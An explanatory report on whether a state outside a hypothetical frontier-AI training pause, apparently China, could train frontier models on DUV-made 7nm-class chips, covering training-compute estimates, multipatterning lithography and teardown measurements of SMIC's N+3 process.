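# Whether Older-Node Chips Made Without EUV Can Train Frontier AI Models

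## The question and how to estimate an answer

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Developers train one by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Factories print the best of these chips with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that the United States and its allies keep out of China. China makes AI chips on older equipment, but they are slower and its factories produce fewer of them.

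Whether a country could train a frontier model on older-node chips made without EUV matters for forecasting the competition between the United States and China. It matters more for any plan to halt frontier training by agreement, because a country that stayed outside the agreement would have to rely largely on chips it could make itself.

### Chips and the machines that print them

A chip is a piece of silicon carrying billions of transistors, tiny electronic switches joined by layers of wiring. Factories called fabs use light to print the pattern of each layer onto a round silicon wafer, a step called lithography. They then cut the wafer into rectangles called dies. The more finely a fab can print, the more transistors fit on a die and the more arithmetic the die can do.

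The industry sorts its manufacturing methods into generations called process nodes, such as "7nm" and "3nm". The number no longer measures anything on the chip, so transistor density is a better way to compare processes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, puts N3P, a 3nm-class process of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, at roughly 224 million transistors per square millimetre. It puts N+3, the most advanced process that China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, has in mass production, at 113 million. Analysts disagree about how to classify N+3, and Epoch AI itself calls it a 7nm process in one passage and a 5–7nm equivalent in another.

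Kwang and Lee, in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, attribute the gap to the wavelength of the light each method uses. EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, use 13.5-nanometre light. The older method, deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, uses 193-nanometre light and sharpens it with a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer. A fab with only DUV machines must pattern its finest layers in several passes, which costs more and spoils more dies.

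Accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and the Ascend line from the Chinese firm Huawei, are chips built for AI arithmetic. Each is a package of several pieces of silicon. Logic dies do the calculations, and stacks of memory dies beside them, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), hold the data and feed it to the logic at high speed. Both sit on an interposer, a base layer of dense wiring. Lithography limits a single logic die to about 850 square millimetres, so designers now put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. A country that wants its own accelerators therefore needs a supply of advanced memory as well as a fab for logic, and a shortage of either limits its output.

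### What training consumes

Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. Most of the FLOP used to develop a large model have traditionally gone into pre-training, in which the developer feeds the model a vast amount of text, makes it predict each next word or fragment of a word, and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to shrink the error. Each piece of text requires a forward pass through the model to produce the prediction, then a backward pass to work out how every weight should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass. Training on a text therefore takes around three times as many FLOP as running the finished model on the same text.

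Post-training turns the pre-trained model into a usable product. Developers fine-tune it on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, the attempts are scored automatically, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Running the finished model for users is called inference.

These stages load a chip in different ways. When a model generates text, it must read its weights from memory for each new token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of generation, so an accelerator that works well for pre-training may do badly at reinforcement learning. Published totals also vary in what they include. For example, the database documented in Epoch AI's *Estimation* lists fine-tuning in a separate column from the main training figure.

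### A pause with one state outside it

Suppose the states in control of leading-edge chipmaking agree to a pause. They stop training models larger than those they already have, so their best existing models become a frozen frontier. One state, the holdout, refuses to join, and the coalition denies it accelerators, HBM and the tools for making either. The holdout keeps the fabs, machines and chips it already owns and continues training. Can it reach the frozen frontier, and if so, when?

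Such a coalition would need few members. The Netherlands has ASML, and Taiwan and South Korea have the leading advanced fabs. The Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix are also central to memory chip production. Japan and the United States supply much of the remaining equipment, and American companies earned 46 per cent of global chip design revenue, according to 2021 figures cited by Kwang and Lee.

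Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Without the pause, those gaps would be close to decisive, because the leader would use its advantage to train ever larger models. Once the leader has stopped, the ratio matters much less than the absolute amount of computing power. Nvidia's output is so large that 4 per cent of it may be enough for one very large training run.

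Much of the denial is already in force against China. According to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, the Dutch have barred ASML from selling EUV machines there since 2019 and extended the curbs to top-end DUV machines in 2023. US hardware controls targeted processors until December 2024, when the United States added HBM, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. For accelerators, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, allows case-by-case licences for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 and sets a presumption of denial for anything stronger.

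The restrictions on China have gaps. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter of 2026 before telling investors in November that it had stopped shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Chinese firms could also rent computing power abroad, a route that a US rule narrowed only on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than a set amount of processing power. Converted from the regulators' unit, the threshold in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Older DUV machines remain on sale to China. The MATCH Act would bar most of those sales and the servicing of machines already there, but the US Congress had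 not passed it as of early December 2026.

China still appears to make its chips without EUV, though American officials have questioned this. Verdict's *ASML asserts compliance with China export controls on EUV machines* reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked ASML whether one of its machines could have reached China, and that the company denied shipping any there. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese researchers had built a prototype EUV machine, but a prototype is far from a machine that can run all day in a fab. Epoch AI does not expect China's domestic effort to succeed until after 2030.

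China is also the only realistic holdout. To make accelerators on its own, a state would need a fab at about the 7nm class, a large stock of immersion DUV machines, a memory maker able to stack dies, and a capable chip designer. China has SMIC, at least 340 DUV machines by one estimate cited in the Hindustan Times, the memory maker CXMT, and Huawei. Russia's main chipmaker, Mikron, produces at 90nm and coarser, and 90nm was new in the early 2000s. Tata Electronics is building a fab at Dholera in India with ASML lithography tools, but plans nothing finer than 28nm there. Even if either figure is one node out of date, both countries would still be far behind, since several generations separate 28nm from 7nm. Iran and North Korea have no commercial chipmaking near even 28nm. The Gulf states and parts of South-East Asia host many accelerators, but they import them, so their stock would age without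 replacement if a coalition stopped selling to them.

### The formula

One formula organises the estimate:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × goodput)

Total FLOP is the computation in the final training run. It leaves out experiments and abandoned attempts, which also occupy chips.

The number of chips means working accelerators that the developer can assign to this run. A country's annual production is much larger, because other developers and ordinary users want chips too.

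Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for operations per second, and it depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Huawei's Ascend 950 reaches 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second with 4-bit numbers and half of that with 8-bit ones, so using the wrong figure makes an estimate wrong by a factor of two. The counting convention can cause an error of the same size. Chips perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined step, which Epoch AI counts as two FLOP and some other sources count as one.

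Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak computing speed used for the model's own calculations during training. It is well below 100 per cent, mainly because chips sit idle while they wait for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs.

Goodput is the share of elapsed time spent on training progress that is not later lost. When a chip fails, the run usually stops and restarts from the last saved copy, losing the work done since then. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure about every 26 minutes. Epoch AI's version of the formula has no separate term for goodput. Goodput should be 1 in any estimate whose utilisation figure already includes lost time, to avoid counting that loss twice.

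Analysts also use the formula in reverse to infer the size of training runs when developers have not disclosed it. OpenAI wrote that training the large version of ImageGPT, its 2020 image model, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip. Epoch AI multiplied those days by 86,400 seconds per day, the chip's peak of 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 0.3 to get 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP.

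Suppose a developer wants to do a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, about the 8-bit speed of the Ascend 950. With a utilisation of 0.3 and a goodput of 0.9, the cluster delivers 10<sup>5</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.3 × 0.9 = 2.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful FLOP per second. The run would take 10<sup>26</sup> / (2.7 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 3.7 million seconds, or 43 days. If utilisation were only 0.15, it would take 86 days. At a utilisation of 0.3, about 12,000 chips could finish the run in a year.

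That last trade is more attractive under a pause than in a race. If a company spent a year on one training run, its rivals would normally surpass the model before it was finished. A state trying to catch up while the frontier is paused risks less with a slow run, though it still has to keep the machine running throughout.

The terms affect one another. Adding chips increases the traffic between them, so utilisation tends to drop as the cluster grows, and doubling the number of chips cuts training time by less than half. Memory is not a separate term, but it affects two of them. Scarce HBM limits how many accelerators a country can finish, and slow memory lowers utilisation by leaving the arithmetic units idle.

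### Whether, at what cost, and how soon

People often conflate three questions about Chinese chips: whether the chips could train a frontier model at all, what that would cost, and how soon it could happen.

Going by arithmetic alone, older-node chips can almost always train a frontier model, because enough slow chips running for enough months can do any amount of computation. They would fail only for an engineering reason, such as a cluster so poorly connected that adding chips does not make it faster. How far the chips lag behind Nvidia's does not settle the question. David Dai of the broker Bernstein says in the Hindustan Times that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. He may well be right, but the chips they can already make might still be enough to train a frontier model.

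The older method is clearly more expensive. Industry insiders in the same article put its yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, at about 40 per cent for advanced chips, against a usual 80. That alone doubles the silicon needed for each working die. A private company might give up at such a price, but Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Kwang and Lee that Beijing can go on funding its chip industry without worrying about returns. If he is right, the high cost is weak evidence that China would not pay it. However, once the fabs are running at capacity and the coalition sells no more machines, extra spending buys few extra chips, and supply is limited by time rather than money.

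The timing depends more on how long it takes to collect the chips than on the length of the run. If the fabs in the example made 200,000 accelerators a year and half went to other uses, the developer would need a year to collect its 100,000 chips before starting the 43-day run.

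## How much computation a frontier training run needs

Total FLOP is the first term in the formula, and developers of leading models usually keep it secret. When they publish a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, anyone can estimate the total with one multiplication. Estimates for other models rely on indirect evidence and can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Counting the operations

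A model's weights are also called parameters, and large models have billions or trillions of them. To process one token, meaning a word or a fragment of one, the model multiplies each parameter it uses by an incoming number and adds the product to a sum. That makes two FLOP per parameter on the forward pass, and about six once training adds the backward pass:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

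Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Text that goes through the model twice counts twice.

Epoch AI's documentation shows how accurate this shortcut is for the original Transformer, a 2017 translation model whose design most language models still follow. The model had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens in training, so the shortcut gives 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Most of the difference comes from the embedding layers, which look up stored numbers for each token and do no arithmetic. Without their 62 million parameters, the shortcut gives 6.8 × 10<sup>18</sup>, within 3 per cent of the full count.

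The shortcut leaves out more in newer models. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the chip analyst Ryan Cunningham (2026) says it omits attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others around it, and the traffic between chips. He treats the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Attention could matter a good deal for models that read long documents, because doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation that standard attention needs.

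### Models that use a fraction of their parameters

Many large models are now mixtures of experts. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The others add no computation for that token, but they still take up memory because the router may pick them for the next one.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is an extreme case. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 104 billion of them per token, according to the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). It uses only 16 of its 896 experts (1.8 per cent) at a time, but 3.7 per cent of its parameters are active because other parts of the model work on every token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from another Chinese developer, activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

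Applying the formula to four models shows how little a model's headline size matters for training computation. The figures for Moonshot's earlier model come from its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), and those for A.X K2, a model from the South Korean company SK Telecom, from *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is a dense model, so it uses every parameter for every token. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total, which implies the token count in the table.

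| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 35 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion (implied) | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

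Llama and Kimi K2 trained on almost the same amount of text. K2 has more than twice as many parameters, but its training took about a thirteenth as many FLOP.

The main weakness of the Kimi K3 estimate is the token count, which Moonshot has not disclosed. Cunningham used 35 trillion, the figure for LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese company Meituan. This gives 6 × (1.04 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Cunningham's own total is 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, but the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty over tokens. If K3 trained on only as much text as K2, the total would fall to about 10<sup>25</sup>. That is a reasonable floor, because Moonshot probably did not give a model with three times as many active parameters less text than its predecessor. If K3 trained on 70 trillion tokens, the total would be 4.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

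If all 2.8 trillion parameters had been active, training on the same text would have required 5.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, more than Epoch AI estimates for any model.

### Published estimates for closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI do not publish the parameter and token counts of their leading models. Epoch AI therefore estimates training compute from the hardware and the length of the run, as it did for ImageGPT. When it lacks those details too, it can fit a curve to the test scores of models whose training compute it knows, then read off the compute that would match the score of the model in question. On models with known totals, these score-based estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

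These are its main estimates for closed models, in order of release:

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

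Epoch AI rates the Grok 3 estimate as high-precision because xAI and Musk have spoken publicly about the hardware and training time, but it calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Its documentation also gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the inputs come from second-hand reports. The 90 per cent interval for speculative estimates extends a factor of 31 in either direction, which for GPT-4 means about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 6.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

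Epoch AI appears not to have published a training-compute estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two that Moonshot ranks above K3. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The test-score method is little help with newer models. Epoch AI does not apply it to reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering, and better algorithms now produce higher scores from the same training compute.

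Larger runs may well have taken place. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether any training run would reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP before June 2027 (*Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025).

### Computation outside the final run

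The six-FLOP rule covers only pre-training. Reinforcement learning requires additional computation, and for recent models it is a large undertaking. Moonshot trained nine teacher models for K3, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then trained a single model to reproduce what the nine had learned. Across training and testing, Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes, small isolated computers in which the model tried tasks.

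Reinforcement learning also takes more chip time per FLOP than pre-training. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning.

Experiments take still more computation. Before a developer commits to a long run, it trains many smaller models to find out which designs and data work, because a mistake in the final run could waste months of a cluster's time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, from a podcast: "You want to be sure that you’ve algorithmically got the right thing". The developer also generates synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, and trains some models that it never releases.

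Denain and Wu measured the share of research and development compute spending that went to final training runs at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, and 9.6 per cent of it went to the final training of released models. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the training cost of each company's released models, which came to 22.6 per cent of the total for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai. Total research compute therefore cost between four and ten times as much as the final runs.

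The MiniMax figure is the least certain, because about 40 per cent of the company's training total comes from a rough estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share drops to about 12 per cent, but this is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Cunningham's rule of thumb, that the final run takes a fifth or less of a programme's compute, roughly fits all three companies.

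All three percentages measure money rather than FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of FLOP would be lower. For a holdout state, spending on chip rental is the better guide because it tracks chip time, and a chip that sits idle while engineers debug a failed job is still unavailable for other work.

More recent spending data are consistent with this but do not list spending on final training runs separately. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, at least 66 per cent of it on training, research and the company's own use of its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

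A holdout might need fewer experiments than the leaders did, because it could copy methods that others had already tested. Denain and Wu looked for this effect and found mixed evidence. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea, but Z.ai, which also trails the frontier, divided its compute in much the same proportions as OpenAI. Experiments are also easier to find hardware for than a final run, because they are separate jobs that a developer can spread over smaller clusters and different makes of chip, keeping its largest cluster for the final run.

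### Three targets

Three sizes of final run cover the range that matters for a holdout.

The smallest is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, enough for a strong open model. It is about half the estimate for Kimi K3 and three times the estimate for Kimi K2. Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above this level by mid-2025.

The middle target is 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, which is the largest known run by Epoch AI's count.

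The largest figure, 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, is an assumption about where a coalition might freeze the frontier. It is ten times Grok 4's total, a level that Epoch AI's growth trend reaches in December 2026, 17 months after that model's release. Epoch AI's range of four- to sixfold annual growth gives between 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> and 6.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for the same month. The figure extrapolates a trend and does not come from any known run, so the true frontier may be lower and the target is demanding.

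The example cluster of 100,000 chips, which delivers 2.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful FLOP per second, would finish the smallest target run in about four days, the middle one in seven months and the largest in nearly six years. If the whole programme took four to ten times the chip time of its final run, the middle target would use the equivalent of that cluster for between two and a half and six years.

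### FLOP as a measure of capability

Defining the frontier by a fixed number of FLOP is questionable because models trained with similar amounts of computation can differ greatly in capability. GPT-4 and Kimi K3 have almost the same estimated total, about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but K3, which came out three years later, is far more capable. Moonshot reports that K3's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of K2, which was only a year old. In 2023 a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and that number became shorthand for a frontier model. Cunningham points out that K3's total is about a quarter of that, although Western commentators call it frontier-class.

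A fixed threshold also becomes less useful for identifying frontier models as more developers cross it. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations, in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

Extra computation does not guarantee a better model either. According to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, Grok 4 had the largest pre-training run of its time, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. A model can also improve without new pre-training. In July 2026 DeepSeek updated V4-Flash with more post-training, keeping its architecture and size the same. The company reported that the updated model substantially outperformed the preview of the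 larger V4-Pro on several agent and coding tests.

Among models of the same period built with similar methods, however, compute still predicts test scores fairly well, which is why Epoch AI could estimate compute from scores to within a factor of 2.2 on average.

A FLOP target is therefore best understood as the computation needed to repeat a run with the methods its developer had at the time. A holdout with better algorithms would need fewer FLOP to match the same model, so the two larger targets probably overstate the computation needed to catch up, and by more the longer the frontier stays frozen. The smallest target is more likely to be too low, because a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP produces a strong open model only with methods as good as those of 2026. GPT-4 used about twice that computation and would be a weak model today.

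## How 7nm-class and 5nm-class chips are printed without EUV

The next two terms in the formula, the number of chips and the speed of each, depend on how many transistors a fab can print on a wafer. SMIC has only DUV machines, so it patterns its finest layers in several passes, a technique called multipatterning.

### Where a single exposure stops

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern of one layer, and a lens shrinks the image onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. ASML, in *CD = k1 • λ / NA*, gives the rule for the smallest feature such a machine can print:

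smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how much light the lens can collect. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but the water in an immersion machine lets ASML's best DUV models reach 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. The k1 factor covers everything else that affects sharpness, such as how light strikes the mask, and has a physical minimum of 0.25.

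At that limit, an immersion machine prints features of 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm. Engineers usually quote the pitch, the width of one line plus one gap, which is 71.5 nm. Factories need some margin, so engineers treat a pitch of 76 to 80 nm, or a k1 of about 0.27 to 0.28, as the practical floor. *Benchmarking of EUV lithography line/space patterning versus immersion lithography multipatterning schemes* (Raley, Mack and colleagues, 2018) uses 80 nm, and figures in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by the semiconductor blogger chentfred, imply 76 nm. ASML's newest EUV machines have a smaller aperture of 0.55, but their 13.5 nm light lowers the theoretical limit on feature size from 35.7 nm to 6.1 nm.

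A 7nm-class chip needs much finer pitches than 76 nm. Raley and colleagues reprint an industry table of pitches for the 7nm processes of 2018. The fins, thin upright ridges of silicon that carry the current in a transistor, repeat every 29 to 30 nm. The gates that switch the transistors repeat every 56 to 57 nm, and the finest metal wires every 40 nm. The wiring higher up the chip is coarser, and a fab can still print much of it in one exposure.

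### Splitting the pitch

The simplest remedy is double exposure. The designer puts alternate lines on two masks, so that neither mask has a pitch below the single-exposure limit. The fab prints and etches the first set of lines, then prints and etches the second set in the gaps. This halves the pitch to about 38 nm. Its weakness is overlay error, the misalignment between the two exposures. If the second set lands 3 nm to the left, every second gap is 3 nm too narrow and the others are 3 nm too wide.

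Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids that problem by using one exposure for all the lines. Raley and colleagues, at the toolmaker Tokyo Electron and the measurement firm Fractilia, printed lines at an 80 nm pitch and etched them into a layer to form temporary ridges. They coated the ridges with a thin, even film, then etched it off the flat surfaces, which left a wall on each side of every ridge. They removed the ridges and used the walls, which had a 40 nm pitch, as the stencil for etching the layer below. Because the film is even in thickness, the two edges of each wall follow each other closely and the lines vary little in width.

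Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) does this twice. Raley and colleagues printed lines at a 120 nm pitch, formed walls at 60 nm, used those walls to make new ridges, and ended with lines at 30 nm. Starting from 76 nm, the same method would reach 19 nm, which is finer than any layer of a 7nm-class or 5nm-class chip requires.

| Method | Exposures for the lines | Finest pitch with 193 nm immersion |
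|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 1 | 76–80 nm |
| Double exposure | 2 | 38–40 nm |
| SADP | 1 | 38–40 nm |
| SAQP | 1 | 19–20 nm |

The wavelength therefore does not stop SMIC from printing 5nm-class lines, but quality suffers as the lines get finer. In Raley and colleagues' test, line-edge roughness had grown to 10.5 per cent of the line width after quadruple patterning, and gap width varied by about 12 per cent. An error in the size of the ridges also shifts the walls, so wide and narrow gaps alternate even with only one exposure.

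### Cuts, overlay and the price of extra steps

Both self-aligned methods produce long, unbroken parallel lines, but a circuit needs wires that start and stop in particular places. The fab therefore adds exposures with cut masks, which open small windows where it removes part of a line or keeps a wire from forming. Raley and colleagues count three immersion exposures for a fine metal layer, one for the quadruple patterning and two for the cuts, where an EUV machine would need one. The total can be higher, and chentfred counts up to five masks for a method of making a metal layer with a 24 nm pitch that SMIC applied to patent in October 2024.

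Cut masks reintroduce overlay error. On a layer with a 32 nm pitch, where lines and gaps are 16 nm each, a window that cuts one line must cover its full width without reaching the neighbouring lines, so each edge of the window can be off by at most 8 nm. Misalignment, rough edges and errors in the window's size must together stay within that 8 nm.

Fabs can loosen this tolerance with self-aligned blocks. They make neighbouring lines out of different materials and choose an etch that attacks only one of them, so a window that overlaps the next line leaves that line intact. According to SemiWiki, this takes two masks, one for each material, which adds an exposure.

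Each exposure also requires its own coating, developing, etching, cleaning and inspection, and the added deposition steps need machines too, so wafers take longer to finish. A layer that needs three exposures occupies the lithography machines about three times as long as a layer that needs one, so a fab with a fixed number of machines produces fewer wafers. Each added step can also ruin dies. If 30 extra steps each ruined 1 per cent of the remaining good dies, only about 74 per cent would survive.

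Errors in the wiring are especially harmful. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* notes that chips tend to get worse gradually as transistors vary more, whereas yield in the metal layers can collapse suddenly once errors exceed what the design allows. A slightly slower transistor may still work, but two wires that touch make a short circuit.

SMIC was not the first to make 7nm chips without EUV. TechInsights' *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* notes that TSMC and Intel both did so, though production took longer and yields were probably lower. The industry table for 2018 lists quadruple patterning for the fins, double patterning for the gates and finest wires, and three exposures for the contact holes. It shows EUV arriving in 2019, first for contacts and the vertical links between metal layers. SMIC's N+2, which Huawei used in its Kirin 9000s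 phone processor in 2023, is reportedly a close copy of TSMC's N7, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. TSMC sold N7 in volume, so doubts about DUV concern later nodes.

### Inside the Kirin 9030

SMIC's next process, N+3, first appeared in another Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) describes a teardown of the chip for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Ahmad and Wagner photographed the die, cut thin slices through its logic and memory in two directions, and measured them with an electron microscope. They compared the chip with MediaTek's Helio G99, a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on N6, a refined 7nm process that uses some EUV.

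| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest metal layer, pitch | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Next metal layer, pitch | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Third metal layer, pitch | 40 nm | about 40 nm |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

The density figures are weighted averages for two common building blocks, with a weight of 60 per cent on a simple logic gate and 40 per cent on a circuit that stores one bit. Designers arrange such blocks, called standard cells, in rows of fixed height, and a cell's area grows with its height and the gate pitch. N+3 fits 5 per cent more transistors into the same area because its cells are 5 per cent shorter and the gate pitches are equal.

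The lowest metal layer has the clearest marks of multipatterning. Its 32.5 nm pitch is too fine for self-aligned double patterning, and its wires alternate between widths of 21.5 and 24 nm, as quadruple patterning produces. Double patterning is enough for the two layers above. The fin pitch of 32 nm, a quarter of 128 nm, also points to quadruple patterning. Cross-sections show how many times a fab split the pitch but not what light it used, so they do not strictly prove that SMIC had no EUV machine. However, a fab with one would have little reason to use quadruple patterning at 32.5 nm, since it is harder than using EUV.

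Intel's Panther Lake processors, which use its much newer 18A process, have a lowest metal pitch of 36 nm, so SMIC's pitch is about 10 per cent tighter. Ahmad and Wagner call the comparison true but cherry-picked. The lowest wires only make short connections inside a cell, and Intel can space them more loosely because it delivers power from the back of the wafer. SMIC's N+3 process has 38 per cent fewer transistors per square millimetre than the densest version of 18A.

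SMIC also used two techniques to reach N6's density that N6 did not need. It placed electrical contacts directly on top of the active part of the transistor, which makes cells shorter, and it fitted three wires in the second metal layer for every two gates, where TSMC fits one per gate. Density is a poor guide to power use. Apple's efficiency core performs 20 per cent better on integer tasks than the Kirin's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for the Kirin core. Part of that gap comes from Huawei's core designs, and part from Apple's use of newer TSMC processes.

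### Whether N+3 is a 5nm process

Before anyone opened the chip, observers guessed that it used a 5nm process, a 6nm process or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that N+3 is a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7nm technology, though significantly less scaled down than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes. TechInsights later reconstructed every layer and the full set of masks in its *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, but only subscribers can see the detailed measurements.

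Ahmad and Wagner treat about 138 million transistors per square millimetre as equal to the density of TSMC's N5, so N+3 is 18 per cent less dense than N5 and 5 per cent denser than N6. On density alone, "6nm-class" is the best label. Heise online, however, classes N+3 with improved 7nm processes such as N7, while Tom's Hardware places it between 7nm and 5nm.

The two teardowns are harder to reconcile on how SMIC achieved the gains. Tom's Hardware inferred from TechInsights' wording that the transistors' basic dimensions had hardly changed since N+2 and that the gains came from wiring and layout. Six months later, Ahmad and Wagner measured a 9.5 per cent cut in both gate pitch and cell height, which together make a cell 18 per cent smaller. Their measurements are better evidence than Tom's Hardware's inference from a summary. In both accounts, the wiring is the weak point, and the TechInsights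 analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy told Tom's Hardware that he expected "significant yield challenges" because of the tight metal pitch.

Huawei's own figures have made the label harder to settle. He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, puts the density of the Kirin 9030 Pro at about 155 million transistors per square millimetre in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026). That is 37 per cent higher than Ahmad and Wagner's figure for the same process, and comparing it with their figure for N5 would make SMIC's process look denser than TSMC's 5nm process. The two figures must have been counted differently, so Huawei's is useful only for comparing one Huawei chip with another.

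### Two more steps with the same machines

Ahmad and Wagner also worked out how much further SMIC could shrink its cells without EUV. Their N+4 and N+5 are projections of what the measurements leave room for. Each density follows from the area of the cell:

density ≈ 113.4 × (57 × 228) ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

SMIC's N+4 would have a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 198 nm, which gives 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as N5. SMIC would reach this density by running four of the lowest wires through each cell, instead of the five in N+3, and by moving the two kinds of transistor in the cell closer together. Intel has already reached a 54 nm gate pitch without EUV.

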